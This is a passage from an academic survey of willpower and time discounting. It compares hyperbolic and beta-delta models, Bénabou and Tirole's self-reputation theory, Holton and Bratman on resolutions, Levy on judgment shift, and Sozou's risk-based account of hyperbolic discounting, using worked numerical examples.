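In the earlier 60/100 example, setting β to 0.5 and δ to 1 halves the value of any delayed reward, however long the delay. When the smaller-sooner reward (SS) is available, it is worth 60 and the larger-later one (LL) is worth 50, so the person takes SS. A day or a year earlier, both are in the future and are worth 30 and 50, so she plans to wait. The hyperbolic discounter's preference for LL weakens gradually and reverses half a day before SS arrives, whereas this person's preference is as strong the night before as it was a year earlier.

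The two curves differ more visibly if SS is 90. A hyperbolic discounter with *k* at 1 per day starts to prefer SS eight days ahead. The β-δ discounter still values SS at 45 and the later reward at 50 until SS is available immediately. Ainslie thinks that people often give in to real temptations early, and mentions the binge or wasteful purchase that a person has decided on days before. That would count against the β-δ model unless the person was already getting pleasure from looking forward to it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, list such pleasures of anticipation among the things researchers have confused with present bias or with evidence against it.

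O'Donoghue and Rabin also argue that β-δ, which economists chose largely because it was easy to work with, may fit the psychology better than the hyperbola does. If present bias concerns only the present, it should disappear when even the earlier of two rewards is delayed. They count it in favour of β-δ when experiments with such choices find little departure from exponential discounting. They admit that hardly anyone has compared the two formulas directly. Psychologists have mostly tested the hyperbola against the exponential, and economists have mostly studied β-δ alone.

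They also argue that exponential discounting cannot explain noticeable impatience over a single day. Suppose someone cares 1 percent more about enjoyment today than tomorrow. If she discounted exponentially, a year's delay would leave 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6 percent, of a reward's value, and she would care roughly forty times as much about today as about the same day next year. Nobody is that impatient over a year. A steep hyperbola also implies too much impatience over long delays. With *k* at 1 per day, a reward is worth 366 times as much now as it is a year away, but with β at 0.5 and δ at 1 it is worth only twice as much. Ainslie can reply that adults are patient over years because they follow personal rules, but then the curve alone no longer describes their choices.

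The two parameters also let economists estimate impatience about the present separately from impatience about the future. A household that runs up credit-card debt while saving for retirement gives evidence of both. Laibson used the model to explain why people might want to keep their savings out of reach, in assets that, like the goose that laid the golden eggs, are hard to turn into cash. More than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held in 1994 were of this kind. This is weak evidence that people hold such assets for self-control, since they also tend to earn higher returns.

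The formula doesn't specify how long "now" lasts. Economists with monthly spending figures usually treat a month as one period, though each figure may be the sum of thirty daily decisions, each with a small present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that the resulting estimate would make people look far more impatient than they are when simply choosing between today and next month.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

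How a present-biased person behaves depends on whether she anticipates her bias. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) compared a naive person, who believes she will follow her present plans, with a sophisticated one, who has the same β but predicts her future choices correctly.

Each person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films' values rise each week, from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, she always counts the loss of next week's film at half its value.

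| Saturday | Cost of writing it today | How next Saturday's cost feels today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | no Saturdays left |

The naive woman puts the report off on the first Saturday, sincerely intending to write it on the second. On the second, she puts it off again, intending to write it on the third. On the third, she plans for the first time to leave it to the last Saturday, and so she misses the best film.

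The sophisticated woman works backwards. She can see that she would put the report off on the third Saturday, so if she doesn't write it on the second, she will miss the last film, a loss that feels like 6.5. She would rather lose 5, so she writes it on the second Saturday. She knows this on the first Saturday, so she can safely go to the cinema that day. She delays by one week, while someone without present bias wouldn't delay at all.

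Foresight is less helpful when the reward comes first. Suppose instead that each woman has a coupon for just one of the four films. The naive woman plans to wait for the last one but gives in on the third Saturday, when going is worth 8 to her and waiting is worth only 6.5. The sophisticated woman knows that she would give in on the third Saturday. She would therefore go on the second, when the film is worth 5 and waiting for the third is worth only 4 after discounting. Because she expects to give in on the second Saturday, on the first she values waiting at only 2.5, so she spends her coupon on the worst of the four films, which is worth 3.

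This is close to the position of Ainslie's addict, who has little reason to resist tonight because she expects to fail tomorrow. But the woman with the coupon can't improve her prospects by resisting, since her forecast for the third Saturday will be the same whatever she does on the first. Ainslie objects that a sophisticated agent of this kind can only avoid situations in which she would give in, and has no way of becoming more motivated once she is in one.

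### Protecting a reputation with oneself

Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) supplies such a motive by assuming that people don't know how strong their willpower is. A person's β is either high or low, and she finds out which when a temptation is at its height. Afterwards she can't recall the feeling accurately, so she has to judge her willpower from what she did.

The model covers two periods, each with two decisions. Suppose a woman has resolved to go running on two successive Saturdays. Each Saturday morning she decides whether to set out and, halfway round, whether to finish. The following numbers are illustrative, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

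- Staying in bed is worth 2, though in the morning it tempts her as if it were worth 5.
- Setting out and stopping halfway is worth 4.
- Finishing is worth 15, less 6 for the discomfort of the second half, which makes 9.

If she has strong willpower (β of 1), the discomfort feels like 6 and she finishes. If she has weak willpower (β of 0.5), it feels like 12. Finishing would gain her only 11 more than stopping (15 instead of 4), so on the second Saturday, when she has no later run to think about, she stops. That morning, she expects 9 from setting out if she is strong and 4 if she is weak. She needs at least 5 to get out of bed, so she sets out only if she thinks there is at least a 20 percent chance that she is strong.

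If she is weak, she can feel it halfway round on the first Saturday. If she stops and remembers stopping a week later, she will conclude that she is weak, since a strong-willed woman would have finished. She will then stay in bed and get 2 instead of 4, so stopping puts a further 2 at risk. Finishing is now worth 11 plus 2, which exceeds the discomfort of 12, so she finishes.

The extra 2 counts only if she will remember the lapse. If she remembers lapses with probability λ, she finishes when 11 + 2λ is more than 12, so λ has to be above one half. Diaries and separate envelopes for household money don't prevent a lapse directly, but they can help by raising λ. In Bénabou and Tirole's analysis, a diary works even if she has no wish to write down that she stopped halfway. If successes are easy to record and hard to fake convincingly, she records only those, so she can later infer a lapse from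 a blank page.

Her initial confidence that she is strong-willed also matters. If it is above 20 percent, finishing doesn't change it, because she would have finished whichever type she was, and she sets out again the next week. If she starts at 10 percent, she will set out again only if finishing raises her confidence, which it can't do if a weak-willed woman always finishes. With perfect memory for lapses, the weak-willed woman finishes about 44 percent of the time, which is just rare enough for a completed run to raise her confidence to 20 percent. If her parents had made her finish the first run, she would have learned nothing from it, would still be at 10 percent, and would stay in bed once they left her to decide. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that outside control helps people with very little self-confidence, harms those with a moderate amount and makes no difference to the rest.

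The model also shows how past abstinence can give a person a reason to abstain now, contrary to the complaint that Scott-Kakures took from Bratman. The runner has an ordinary causal reason to finish, because her first choice changes what she will believe next Saturday, and that belief determines whether she sets out. This reason is odd, though, because she knows at the moment of temptation that her will is weak, and she carries on to keep herself from concluding this later.

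Bénabou and Tirole's model assumes that people forget how strong their past temptations were. They cite research in which patients' reports of pain during medical procedures differed systematically from their assessments afterwards, along with similar findings on hunger and craving. These findings make it plausible that people misremember the strength of a temptation, but it remains unclear whether they forget so much that their own conduct is their best evidence of it.

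### When a rule becomes a compulsion

Some lapses have good excuses. In a second version of the model, the runner always remembers her lapses, but the discomfort varies. Suppose it is 6 on four days out of five and 14 on the fifth, when there is a storm. On a stormy day, finishing gains her 11 but causes her 14 in discomfort even if she has strong willpower, so by her own long-run standards she should stop.

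She may still finish. A strong-willed woman who sets out next Saturday can expect 8 on average, compared with 2 if she stays in bed. If stopping in the storm would keep her in bed next week, she would lose the difference of 6, which is more than the 3 she would save by stopping.

Whether stopping has this effect depends on what she already believes. With these numbers, she now sets out only if she thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance that she is strong-willed. Suppose she can tell afterwards that the weather really was bad. If her belief is above 25 percent and she expects to stop in storms whether or not she is strong-willed, she learns nothing about herself from stopping and runs again next week. If her belief is below 25 percent, stopping because of a storm leaves it too low for another attempt, so a strong-willed woman has to finish in the storm to prove herself.

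Bénabou and Tirole distinguish four patterns. The weak and strong wills in the table are two possibilities for the same woman. In all four patterns, she stops in a storm if her will is weak.

| Pattern | Strong will, ordinary day | Strong will, storm | Weak will, ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | finishes | stops | stops |
| Flexible | finishes | stops | finishes |
| Bright line | finishes | finishes | finishes |
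| Compulsive | finishes | finishes | stops |

The flexible rule is usually the best of these, but it works only if a weak-willed woman values her reputation enough to put up with the discomfort of an ordinary day. Here she does, because her reputation is worth 13 to her and the discomfort feels like 12. If the discomfort felt like 15, no rule would keep her going, yet a strong-willed woman might still finish in every storm to show that she wasn't weak. This compulsive pattern is as rigid as the bright line but doesn't help the weak-willed. Even a confident person can fall into it. If a strong-willed woman treats every lapse as proof of weakness, she will avoid lapsing, so only weak-willed people lapse and her belief turns out to be correct.

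The flexible rule fails when the runner can't tell later whether the weather was really bad, because she could claim bad weather every week. A weak-willed runner then stops more often on ordinary days, while a strong-willed one becomes more compulsive because she can no longer rely on a genuine excuse. Bénabou and Tirole present these opposite effects as a new prediction that experiments could test. They also apply the model to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, who can seem to give the future too much weight but, in their reading, fear giving it too little. The reading is ingenious, but nothing in the model shows that these conditions begin with doubts about willpower.

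### Ainslie's objection to the β-δ curve

Ainslie regards Bénabou and Tirole as an exception among economists, because their agent resists while the temptation is in front of her and she is free to take it. He calls this "eyes open" self-control and thinks other β-δ models miss it. But he objects that Bénabou and Tirole explain it indirectly, since they need imperfect memory to make a person's choices informative, whereas he thinks the high tail of the hyperbola supplies the motive directly. He writes that β-δ curves predict the effect of bundling "so weakly that they could be said to contradict it."

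This doesn't hold in general. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, two daily choices between 60 and 100 are enough for LL to come out ahead, whereas the hyperbolic discounter with *k* at 1 needed four. Taking SS both times is worth 60 + 30, or 90, and taking LL both times is worth 50 + 50, or 100, so the β-δ discounter has a motive to take LL both times. But the plan to take SS today and LL tomorrow is worth 110, so she also needs some reason to think that an exception today will lead to another tomorrow.

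The result depends on δ, as the same daily choices show when β stays at 0.5.

| δ per day | Daily choices needed before LL is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.7 | no number is enough |

When δ is between 0.6 and 0.75, the person prefers LL at a distance and SS close up, so she has resolutions to break, but no bundle of daily choices, however long, favours keeping them. Above 0.75, a long enough bundle does. The spacing of the choices also matters. In Ainslie's illustration with rewards ten time units apart, δ is 0.794. With that δ, a bundle of five choices would be enough if they were one unit apart. If they were ten units apart, no number would be enough, whereas the hyperbolic discounter would need twelve.

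So the objection holds only for people who discount the future steeply even apart from their present bias. Ainslie accepts that a β-δ bundle can favour LL if long-run discounting is already low, but replies that low long-run discounting itself needs explaining. Children start out impatient, so an adult who discounts the long run only slightly must have learned to. He argues that a steep exponential curve would give her no motive to learn, whereas the hyperbola's high tail would.

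Economists can answer that almost everyone they study has a δ close to 1 over a day, because otherwise people would hardly save at all. But those people are adults, and Ainslie also expects adults to have a δ close to 1. Testing the two accounts against each other would require finding out whether patience about the distant future comes before self-control or develops along with it.

Ainslie's charge that economists insist on unique predictions fits Bénabou and Tirole less well, since their runner can have up to three stable patterns of behaviour under the same conditions, depending on how she interprets her lapses. But they rejected a model closer to Ainslie's truce between successive selves, in which a person knows her willpower exactly and keeps to a rule for fear that one lapse will end it. They did so partly because almost any behaviour could then be stable, and partly because she could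 simply agree with herself to start again after a lapse. She can't do that in their own model, because the lapse has changed what she believes about herself.

Some researchers doubt that discounting deserves so much attention. Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, argues that Ainslie gives it too much weight as the problem willpower has to overcome. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who did much to establish present bias in economics, think that taste, prices and early peer pressure explain far more of the variation in how much people smoke than differences in β do.

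The two accounts of personal rules make different predictions about people who remember their temptations accurately. If the runner could recall exactly how hard the first run had been for her, in Bénabou and Tirole's model she would learn nothing more from whether she had finished, and would have no reputation to protect. Ainslie's account requires only that she be unsure what she will do next time. People with accurate memories of temptation should therefore get no help from personal rules in Bénabou and Tirole's model, but could get as much as anyone in Ainslie's. When Bénabou and Tirole published their model, they knew of no study that had directly tested whether rules work through self-reputation.

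## Holton and Bratman: resolutions as intentions that should hold

Bénabou and Tirole's runner finishes because she would lose too much by stopping, and Ainslie's smoker refuses a cigarette for much the same reason. Each does what she most wants to do after considering everything at stake. Holton thinks these accounts leave out the resolution. On his view, a resolution is a mental state distinct from any desire or prediction, and it can govern what a person does even when her strongest desire is to do something else.

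Holton accepts Ainslie's description of how preferences shift near a temptation. He disagrees about what keeps a resolution in force after the shift.

### Weakness as unreasonable revision

Holton builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's argument that intentions are a third kind of mental state alongside beliefs and desires. Someone who intends to take the noon train has stopped deliberating about it and can plan the rest of her day around it. Her intention can also outlast the desire that led to it. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton argues that resolutions rely on this durability. The smoker forms her resolution on Sunday, when she wants to stop, and it can still motivate her on Wednesday, when she wants a cigarette more than she wants to stop.

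Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. Suppose a man resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and after one day he is desperately thirsty. He isn't weak-willed if he drinks, and if he holds out he is merely stubborn. A smoker isn't weak-willed either if she revises her resolution to quit because she has become convinced, even on poor grounds, that cigarettes are harmless, unless her craving produced the conviction.

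The definition makes weakness of will partly a matter of evaluation. An experimenter can record a switch from the larger-later reward (LL) to the smaller-sooner one (SS), but can't tell from the choices alone whether it was unreasonable.

### Effective and Necessary

If people always act on their strongest desire, Holton suggests, the smoker might succeed because she has a strong desire to be resolute. Although she picked Monday arbitrarily as the day to stop, smoking that day would frustrate this desire. Holton objects that a desire for resoluteness strong enough to beat every craving would be close to a fetish.

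The alternative, which Holton traces to Ainslie, is that she has two further beliefs:

- **Effective:** if she resists this cigarette, she will give up for good.
- **Necessary:** if she doesn't resist it, she never will.

If she doesn't believe Effective, resisting seems useless, and if she doesn't believe Necessary, she can smoke this one and still expect to give up. Holton doubts that a reasonable person would believe both. Refusing the first cigarette is fairly easy but continuing to refuse is hard, so refusing once is little evidence that she will give up. Many smokers give up only after several attempts, so smoking this one doesn't rule out giving up later.

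These are good objections to the two beliefs as Holton states them, but Ainslie's bet doesn't require certainty. In the bet model, *p* is the smoker's chance of abstaining later if she resists now, and *q* is her chance if she lapses. Effective means that *p* is 1, and Necessary means that *q* is 0. But she only needs *p* to exceed *q* by enough to make up for the 10 she gives up by resisting. When she considers ten choices, a difference of 0.28 is enough.

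| What the smoker expects | *p* | *q* | Value of resisting, 10 choices | Value of resisting, 30 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective and Necessary are both true | 1 | 0 | 36.3 | 73.0 |
| A lapse would hurt this attempt but not ruin it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.9 | 21.9 |
| Resisting will get harder | 0.35 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 18.3 |
| She will probably stop in any case | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

The smoker in the second row believes neither Effective nor Necessary, but she still narrowly favours resisting when she considers ten choices together. The smoker in the third row needs a longer series to favour resisting. Holton's point about repeated attempts has real force only in the last row. A smoker who has learned that most people eventually quit may conclude that today's cigarette hardly matters, which leaves her with almost nothing to stake on resisting it.

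Holton puts these objections in a footnote and doesn't rest his case on them. He even gives both beliefs a supporting role. A smoker with no confidence in Effective has little reason to make the effort, and one who believes Necessary will try hard. But he thinks a person can doubt Necessary and still be resolute, and here he and Ainslie really differ. On Ainslie's account, the smoker in the last row has almost no motive to abstain today. On Holton's, she has already settled that she stops today, and she can refuse the cigarette without working out what refusing will achieve. (Monterosso's angel doesn't decide between them, since news that abstaining is pointless would be a good reason to reconsider on Holton's view too.)

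### Signs, causes and time-slices

A harder problem with the bet is whether today's choice affects later ones or is only a sign of them. In *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, Holton compares the smoker's two beliefs with Newcomb's problem. A billionaire who predicts people's choices with 99.9 percent accuracy offers a woman either box A alone or boxes A and B together. Box B contains $1,000. The night before, he put $1 million in box A if he predicted she would take it alone, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both. Taking only box A is excellent evidence that the million is there, but her choice can't affect what the box already contains.

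Refusing a cigarette might be like taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If a smoker's strength of will is already fixed, refusing is a sign of strong will but doesn't strengthen it. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.4. With ten choices in view, the difference between *p* and *q* is worth 14.5, which is more than the 10 she gives up by refusing. But if half of that difference exists only because strong-willed people tend to refuse both today and later, her refusal causes only the other half, worth 7.3, and she should smoke if she cares about what her choice will cause.

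Ainslie can answer that expectations affect conduct, and that much of the difference is therefore causal. This seems right, though incomplete, and it is clearly true of Bénabou and Tirole's runner. But a person who feels that "if I give in now, I always will" can't easily tell how far giving in would cause later lapses and how far it would only show that they were already likely.

In *Planning and Temptation*, which Holton cites, Bratman criticises the idea of a person as a collection of time-slices, brief successive selves with competing interests. Ainslie's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma depends on such selves, but tomorrow's smoker can't do anything for today's smoker in return. Bratman starts instead from one agent who persists through time and makes plans. She doesn't have to bargain with a later self, because the decision she made on Sunday is still hers on Wednesday.

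This weakens the analogy with bargaining more than the bet. A single, continuing person can worry that a lapse today will make her give up tomorrow. Holton notes that Robert Nozick and Alfred Mele both reworked Ainslie's approach without time-slices.

### Refusing to reconsider

Holton argues that people keep resolutions mainly by not reconsidering them. He distinguishes reconsidering a resolution, which means suspending it while deciding whether to change it, from revising it, which means changing it. A suspended resolution seldom survives strong temptation. Holton compares reconsidering under temptation to taking the bolts off a sluice just to feel the force of the water.

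The smoker can't simply put the matter out of her mind, because she lights up without thinking and has to watch for it. Holton therefore describes an intermediate state called rehearsal, in which she reminds herself of the resolution, and perhaps of her reasons for it, without suspending it. Rehearsal is risky. In research that Holton cites, people who concentrated on the benefits of holding out became more likely to give in, because the temptation had already made those benefits seem smaller. This happened only when the rewards for waiting and for yielding were roughly comparable. When the reward for waiting was much larger, thinking about it helped.

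That exception fits Ainslie fairly well, since bundling is meant to set a whole series of later rewards against one cigarette. But it also suggests a limit to his advice, because someone who openly weighs the stakes and finds them close may do worse than someone who never weighs them.

Thoughts are hard to suppress, so Holton has to explain how a person can avoid reconsidering a resolution. He points out that people asked not to think of the number two will fail at once, but they can easily avoid multiplying two large numbers, because multiplication takes a series of steps that they can decline to take. He thinks revising a resolution is similar. The smoker thinks of a cigarette without meaning to, but still has to work through the case for having one.

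In his later book, as Liberman describes it, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to stop smoking and another not to let the first be deflected. Liberman objects that temptation will affect both intentions. If the cigarette seems to give the smoker a reason to smoke, it also seems to give her a reason to intend to smoke, and so to reconsider her intention not to. Since the second intention stands in the way of reconsidering, she seems to have an equally strong reason to drop it too. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which rests on separate reasons, such as wanting to be someone who carries out her plans.

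Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, applies the objection to Liberman's own proposal. A craving that overpowers the desire not to eat doughnuts can presumably overpower the desire to be an effective agent too. Effective agents also don't keep every resolution. An athlete who never departs from her training plan, for example, is likely to injure herself. Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that isn't tempted, but this is little help to the smoker who is already tempted on Wednesday.

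Liberman's argument works best against a person who responds to every apparent reason as soon as it arises. Holton can reply that not reconsidering is largely a trained habit. In the earlier paper he insists that this habit has to be unreflective, because someone who stops to decide whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. The second intention would then work by keeping the person from the deliberation in which she would weigh that intention's merits.

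Ainslie classes all this as suppression, which lasts only as long as it seems worth the trouble. Holton accepts that willpower needs motivation. He describes resolving to have no wine with dinner, knowing that he could resist, and having it anyway because he doesn't much care about a clear head afterwards. But he denies that willpower is only a matter of motivation. Just as a man's speed over a mile depends on his legs as well as the prize, a person with strong willpower may need only a weak desire to be resolute.

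### The felt struggle and ego depletion

Holton's main argument against Ainslie's mechanism is that keeping a resolution feels like holding out against something. If people kept resolutions only because their desire to do so was stronger, it should feel like choosing from an attractive menu, which can be difficult but doesn't feel like resistance. People who act against their inclinations in experiments show physical signs of effort, including a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. Someone who abandons a resolution may also feel shame or guilt, which a diner who regrets their order does not.

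The shame is weak evidence. A person whose confidence depended on keeping a rule would also feel bad after breaking it, probably worse than the diner. The effort is better evidence, but its presence doesn't establish its source. Ainslie attributes it mostly to suppression and thinks that confident resolve can be effortless, as with smokers who feel no urge on the Sabbath. Massin and Gauchot (2021) argue instead that all resolve takes effort and that the supposed exceptions are habits formed by earlier resolve. Even if they are right, Ainslie could attribute the effort to arguing against excuses, which doesn't require a special faculty.

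Holton therefore turned to experiments on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. In one, people who had made themselves eat radishes while chocolates were available gave up sooner on puzzles that were in fact insoluble. In another, people who had hidden their feelings during a film squeezed a handgrip for less time afterwards. Holton argued that neither desires nor resolutions could explain these results, since eating radishes should not weaken a resolution about puzzles. He inferred a single faculty that tires like a muscle, and cited a study in which people who practised self-control for a while, for example by working on their posture, tired less easily.

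This evidence has not held up well. Ainslie reports that when researchers repeated the experiments and corrected for several kinds of bias, they found a small effect or none, though some dispute over methods continues. Researchers also found that expecting a demanding task reduced people's self-control as much as having done one, which a drained supply can't explain. Ainslie suggests that what runs down is people's willingness to go on, which would make the effect a matter of ordinary motives.

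Holton had warned that the research was recent and open to other interpretations, and that the experiments, even if sound, didn't test whether willpower works by blocking reconsideration. Their failure therefore removes most of his case for a muscle-like faculty but barely affects his account of reconsideration.

### Judgment shift

In Holton's later view, if the smoker does reconsider and then smokes, she usually isn't akratic, because her judgment has temporarily shifted in favor of smoking.

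On Liberman's account of Holton's explanation, the smoker sees that she is likely to give in. She also wants to think well of herself, and she is uncomfortable believing that she is about to do what she thinks is wrong. She can't easily change her expectation that she will give in, so she changes her judgment that doing so is wrong. In a passage that Bruxvoort quotes, Holton says that the new valuation results from the person's awareness that she will probably yield, rather than starting the process of yielding.

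This reverses the order of events in Ainslie's basic account, where the value of the cigarette rises first and the smoker gives in as a result. Yet self-prediction matters in both accounts. Ainslie argues that a smoker who expects to fail has less to lose by lapsing, and Holton's account implies that she also has a motive to decide that lapsing is fine. Both effects could operate in the same person.

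Judgment shift matters to the discounting theory because it can produce a lapse without hyperbolic discounting. The patient exponential discounter values tomorrow's 100 at 90, so she passes up an immediate 60. If temptation leads her to persuade herself that the later reward is worth only 65, its present value falls to 58.5 and she takes the 60. The next morning she thinks the later reward was worth 100 all along. Her choices look like those of a hyperbolic discounter even though her discount rate never changed.

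In *Guard against temptation*, Gold treats judgment shift as what decision theorists call a preference reversal, in this case a temporary and predictable one that involves no new information. That description is accurate but covers two different causes. To separate them, a researcher would have to ask people during the temptation what they think the later reward is worth, as well as which reward they want.

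Levy (2011), in *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'*, describes an experiment in which people chose films several days before watching them. Those who had first done a task meant to deplete their self-control picked fewer highbrow films. Nearness can't explain the difference, because both groups chose equally far in advance. Levy concludes that the depleted group had changed their minds about which film was better.

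The experiment is less decisive than Levy suggests. Levy infers that participants had some standing commitment to highbrow films because the control group chose more of them, but such a commitment falls well short of a resolution. The experiment also depends on depletion. On Ainslie's account, the typical shift in judgment is narrower, since his smoker makes an exception "just this once". Levy concedes that this kind of reasoning seems common, and that if temptation usually shifts judgment only about the present occasion, behaviour won't show whether judgment or desire is responsible.

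### Bratman on planning and regret

Anyone who thinks resolutions should hold must explain why it would be rational for a person to refuse a cigarette after a judgment shift, when she now judges that smoking is best. The resolution can't simply count as a new reason. Otherwise people could give themselves a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it, which Bratman calls bootstrapping.

Holton argues that a smoker's resolution to stop today gives her a reason not to reconsider, rather than a reason to refuse her morning cigarette. If she does reconsider, the resolution becomes one consideration among many, and the others may outweigh it. Holton justifies not reconsidering by its results, since people who tend not to reconsider generally do better by their own long-term goals.

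Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, considers a person who has already reconsidered. She likes to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking one glass of wine. Each evening, with a second glass in front of her, she briefly values having it more than refusing, though she still prefers a life of one-glass dinners to a life of two-glass dinners.

Bratman thinks that plans deserve some presumption in their favour, even on reconsideration, because people couldn't coordinate their lives or cooperate with others if they dropped plans freely. But the presumption is normally weak. People base their plans on what they value, so sticking to a plan after the valuation changes would be "policy worship." He therefore needs to explain how the second glass differs from an ordinary change of mind.

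Bratman appeals to anticipated regret. The drinker knows that she will later regret the second glass if she takes it and be glad if she refuses. A planning agent normally identifies with how she will see things at the later time, so this knowledge undermines the authority of what she wants now, and the presumption in favour of her policy stands. The presumption would not stand if she expected to look back on the second glass with pleasure.

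On Bratman's account, the drinker takes the regret she expects as a sign that tonight's ranking doesn't represent her, however mild the bad feeling would be. The regret would be much less effective if she treated it as just another bad outcome to weigh. In the 60/100 example, the hyperbolic discounter would halve tomorrow's regret just as she halves LL, so the regret would have to be worth more than 20 to change her choice.

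Bratman's second argument concerns which attitudes represent where a person stands. He holds that an attitude has this "agential authority" largely because it helps to organise her thought and action over time. The one-glass policy does that every evening, while the urge to make an exception concerns only the glass in front of her, so the policy has the better claim to represent where she stands. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, traces how Bratman first based the appeal to regret on the practical need for stable intentions, and later on agential authority. Hinchman rejects both and proposes that stability is based on a norm of self-constitution, which concerns how a person makes herself a single agent over time.

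The argument from authority seems to give too much weight to whatever is long-standing. It would favour a miser's policy of never spending over his brief wish to buy his daughter a present, because only the policy organises his life. An appeal to regret handles this case better if he would later be glad he bought the present. But a miser as rigid as the compulsive rule-keepers in Bénabou and Tirole's model might regret buying it.

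Bratman asks whether it is rational to refuse the second glass. Answering that doesn't explain how anyone manages to refuse it, since a drinker could accept his whole argument and still take the glass. His view is therefore more compatible with Ainslie's than their disagreement over time-slices suggests. Fear of losing confidence in her policy might stop the drinker, while the prospect of regret makes stopping reasonable.

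### Levy's account without a faculty of willpower

Levy agrees with Holton that lapses usually involve judgment shift but sees no need for a separate faculty to prevent it. He relies on a common distinction in cognitive psychology between fast, automatic processes ("system 1") and slow, effortful ones ("system 2"). A temptation gives a person an argument for giving in, if only that it would be pleasant. Finding and applying the counterargument takes effort. When she is tired or busy she may not make that effort, so she accepts the argument and judges that she may as well give in.

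Levy supports this with a study in which researchers gave people arguments against their own views. Weak arguments persuaded depleted participants more easily than they persuaded other participants, but strong arguments were no more convincing to them. Depleted participants reported paying just as much attention as the others.

Levy objects to Holton's account on the grounds that depletion affects far more than resolutions. Holton had said that doing mathematical problems doesn't deplete self-control, but Levy cites researchers who used a long series of arithmetic problems to deplete it. In another study, spending twelve minutes choosing items for a wedding list depleted people even if they enjoyed it. Depleted people also did worse on intelligence tests. Levy argues that if the same resource is used for arithmetic and wedding lists, it isn't a faculty for keeping resolutions. He concludes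 that weakness of will does occur but isn't a useful category for psychology, because it is only one result of people falling back on quick, automatic thinking.

Holton and Levy both relied on ego depletion, so its poor replication weakens both their arguments. It arguably hurts Levy's more, because his case against Holton consists largely of further depletion studies. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* uses a similar mechanism to explain how addicts' judgments swing back and forth, but describes the support from this research as very indirect. The dispute remains open. In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a roundtable of philosophers on the Brains Blog, Levy again defends judgment shift, while Nora Heinzelmann argues that delay discounting can predict when a person's preferences will reverse.

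Part of Levy's case doesn't depend on depletion. Holton objected that people differ in self-control independently of how well they reason, which is odd if both draw on the same general resource. Levy answers that self-control is partly a skill. In Mischel's experiments, children who had a toy to play with or something pleasant to think about waited much longer for the better treat than children without such help, and Mischel reported that with the right instructions nearly all of them could wait a long time. Levy takes this to show that successful children avoid the struggle with temptation instead of winning it. Holton can accept most of that, since a distracted child isn't reconsidering whether to wait. The results are harder to explain by the discount curve alone, because the distraction changed neither the treats nor the delay.

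## The view that hyperbolic choices come from uncertainty or miscalculation

Ainslie and Holton both assume that preferences shift as a reward comes near. Other researchers accept that people's answers about delayed rewards roughly fit a hyperbola, but doubt that this shows such a shift. A person whose preferences never change could give the same answers if she thought delayed rewards were risky or found them hard to value.

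### An unknown risk of loss

Suppose a stranger offers a woman $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. She may well take the million, because the stranger might not come back. If the choice is instead between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, she may prefer to wait the extra day, since a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for another day. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* to introduce a result that the biologist Peter Sozou published in 1998.

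Sozou starts from the hazard rate, λ, the chance per unit of time that a reward disappears, given that it hasn't yet. If λ is constant and the woman knows it, the reward's chance of surviving a delay of *t* is e^(−λ*t*). If she cares only about the average amount she can expect, she multiplies the reward by this chance, which makes her an exponential discounter with a δ of e^(−λ).

Now suppose that the rate is constant but she doesn't know what it is. She thinks low rates are likelier than high ones, and her beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*. To find the reward's chance of surviving, she averages the exponential curves for all the possible rates, giving each the weight she thinks it deserves:

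$$s(t)=\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{k}\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(1/k+t)}\,d\lambda=\frac{1/k}{1/k+t}=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, with *k* now standing for the average risk she expects instead of her impatience.

A case with two possible rates shows why the average falls more and more slowly. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 50 percent chance of vanishing each day. Its chance of surviving is 75 percent after one day, 62.5 percent after two and 56.25 percent after three. The first day removes a quarter of the value, the second a sixth of what remains and the third a tenth. A reward that lasts several days is probably one of the safe ones, so each further day adds less risk.

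Sozou also showed that other beliefs about the hazard rate lead to other discount curves, so the exact hyperbola depends on the exponential distribution. But any uncertainty about a constant hazard rate makes the discount rate fall with delay.

### Why a person who updates keeps her plans

The woman's hyperbola reflects her beliefs about the risk on one day. If the reward is still there three days later, she has learned that the risk is probably lower than she thought. Her beliefs still follow an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen from *k* to *k*/(1+3*k*), so her discount curve is flatter.

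The table applies this to the usual pair, a smaller-sooner reward (SS) of 60 and a larger-later one (LL) of 100 a day later. Both women start three days before SS with *k* at 1 per day. The first keeps the same curve throughout, as in Ainslie's account. The second discounts only for risk and updates her beliefs as days pass without a loss.

| Time until SS | SS, fixed curve | LL, fixed curve | SS, updated | LL, updated |
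|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 day | 30 | 33.3 | 45 | 60 |
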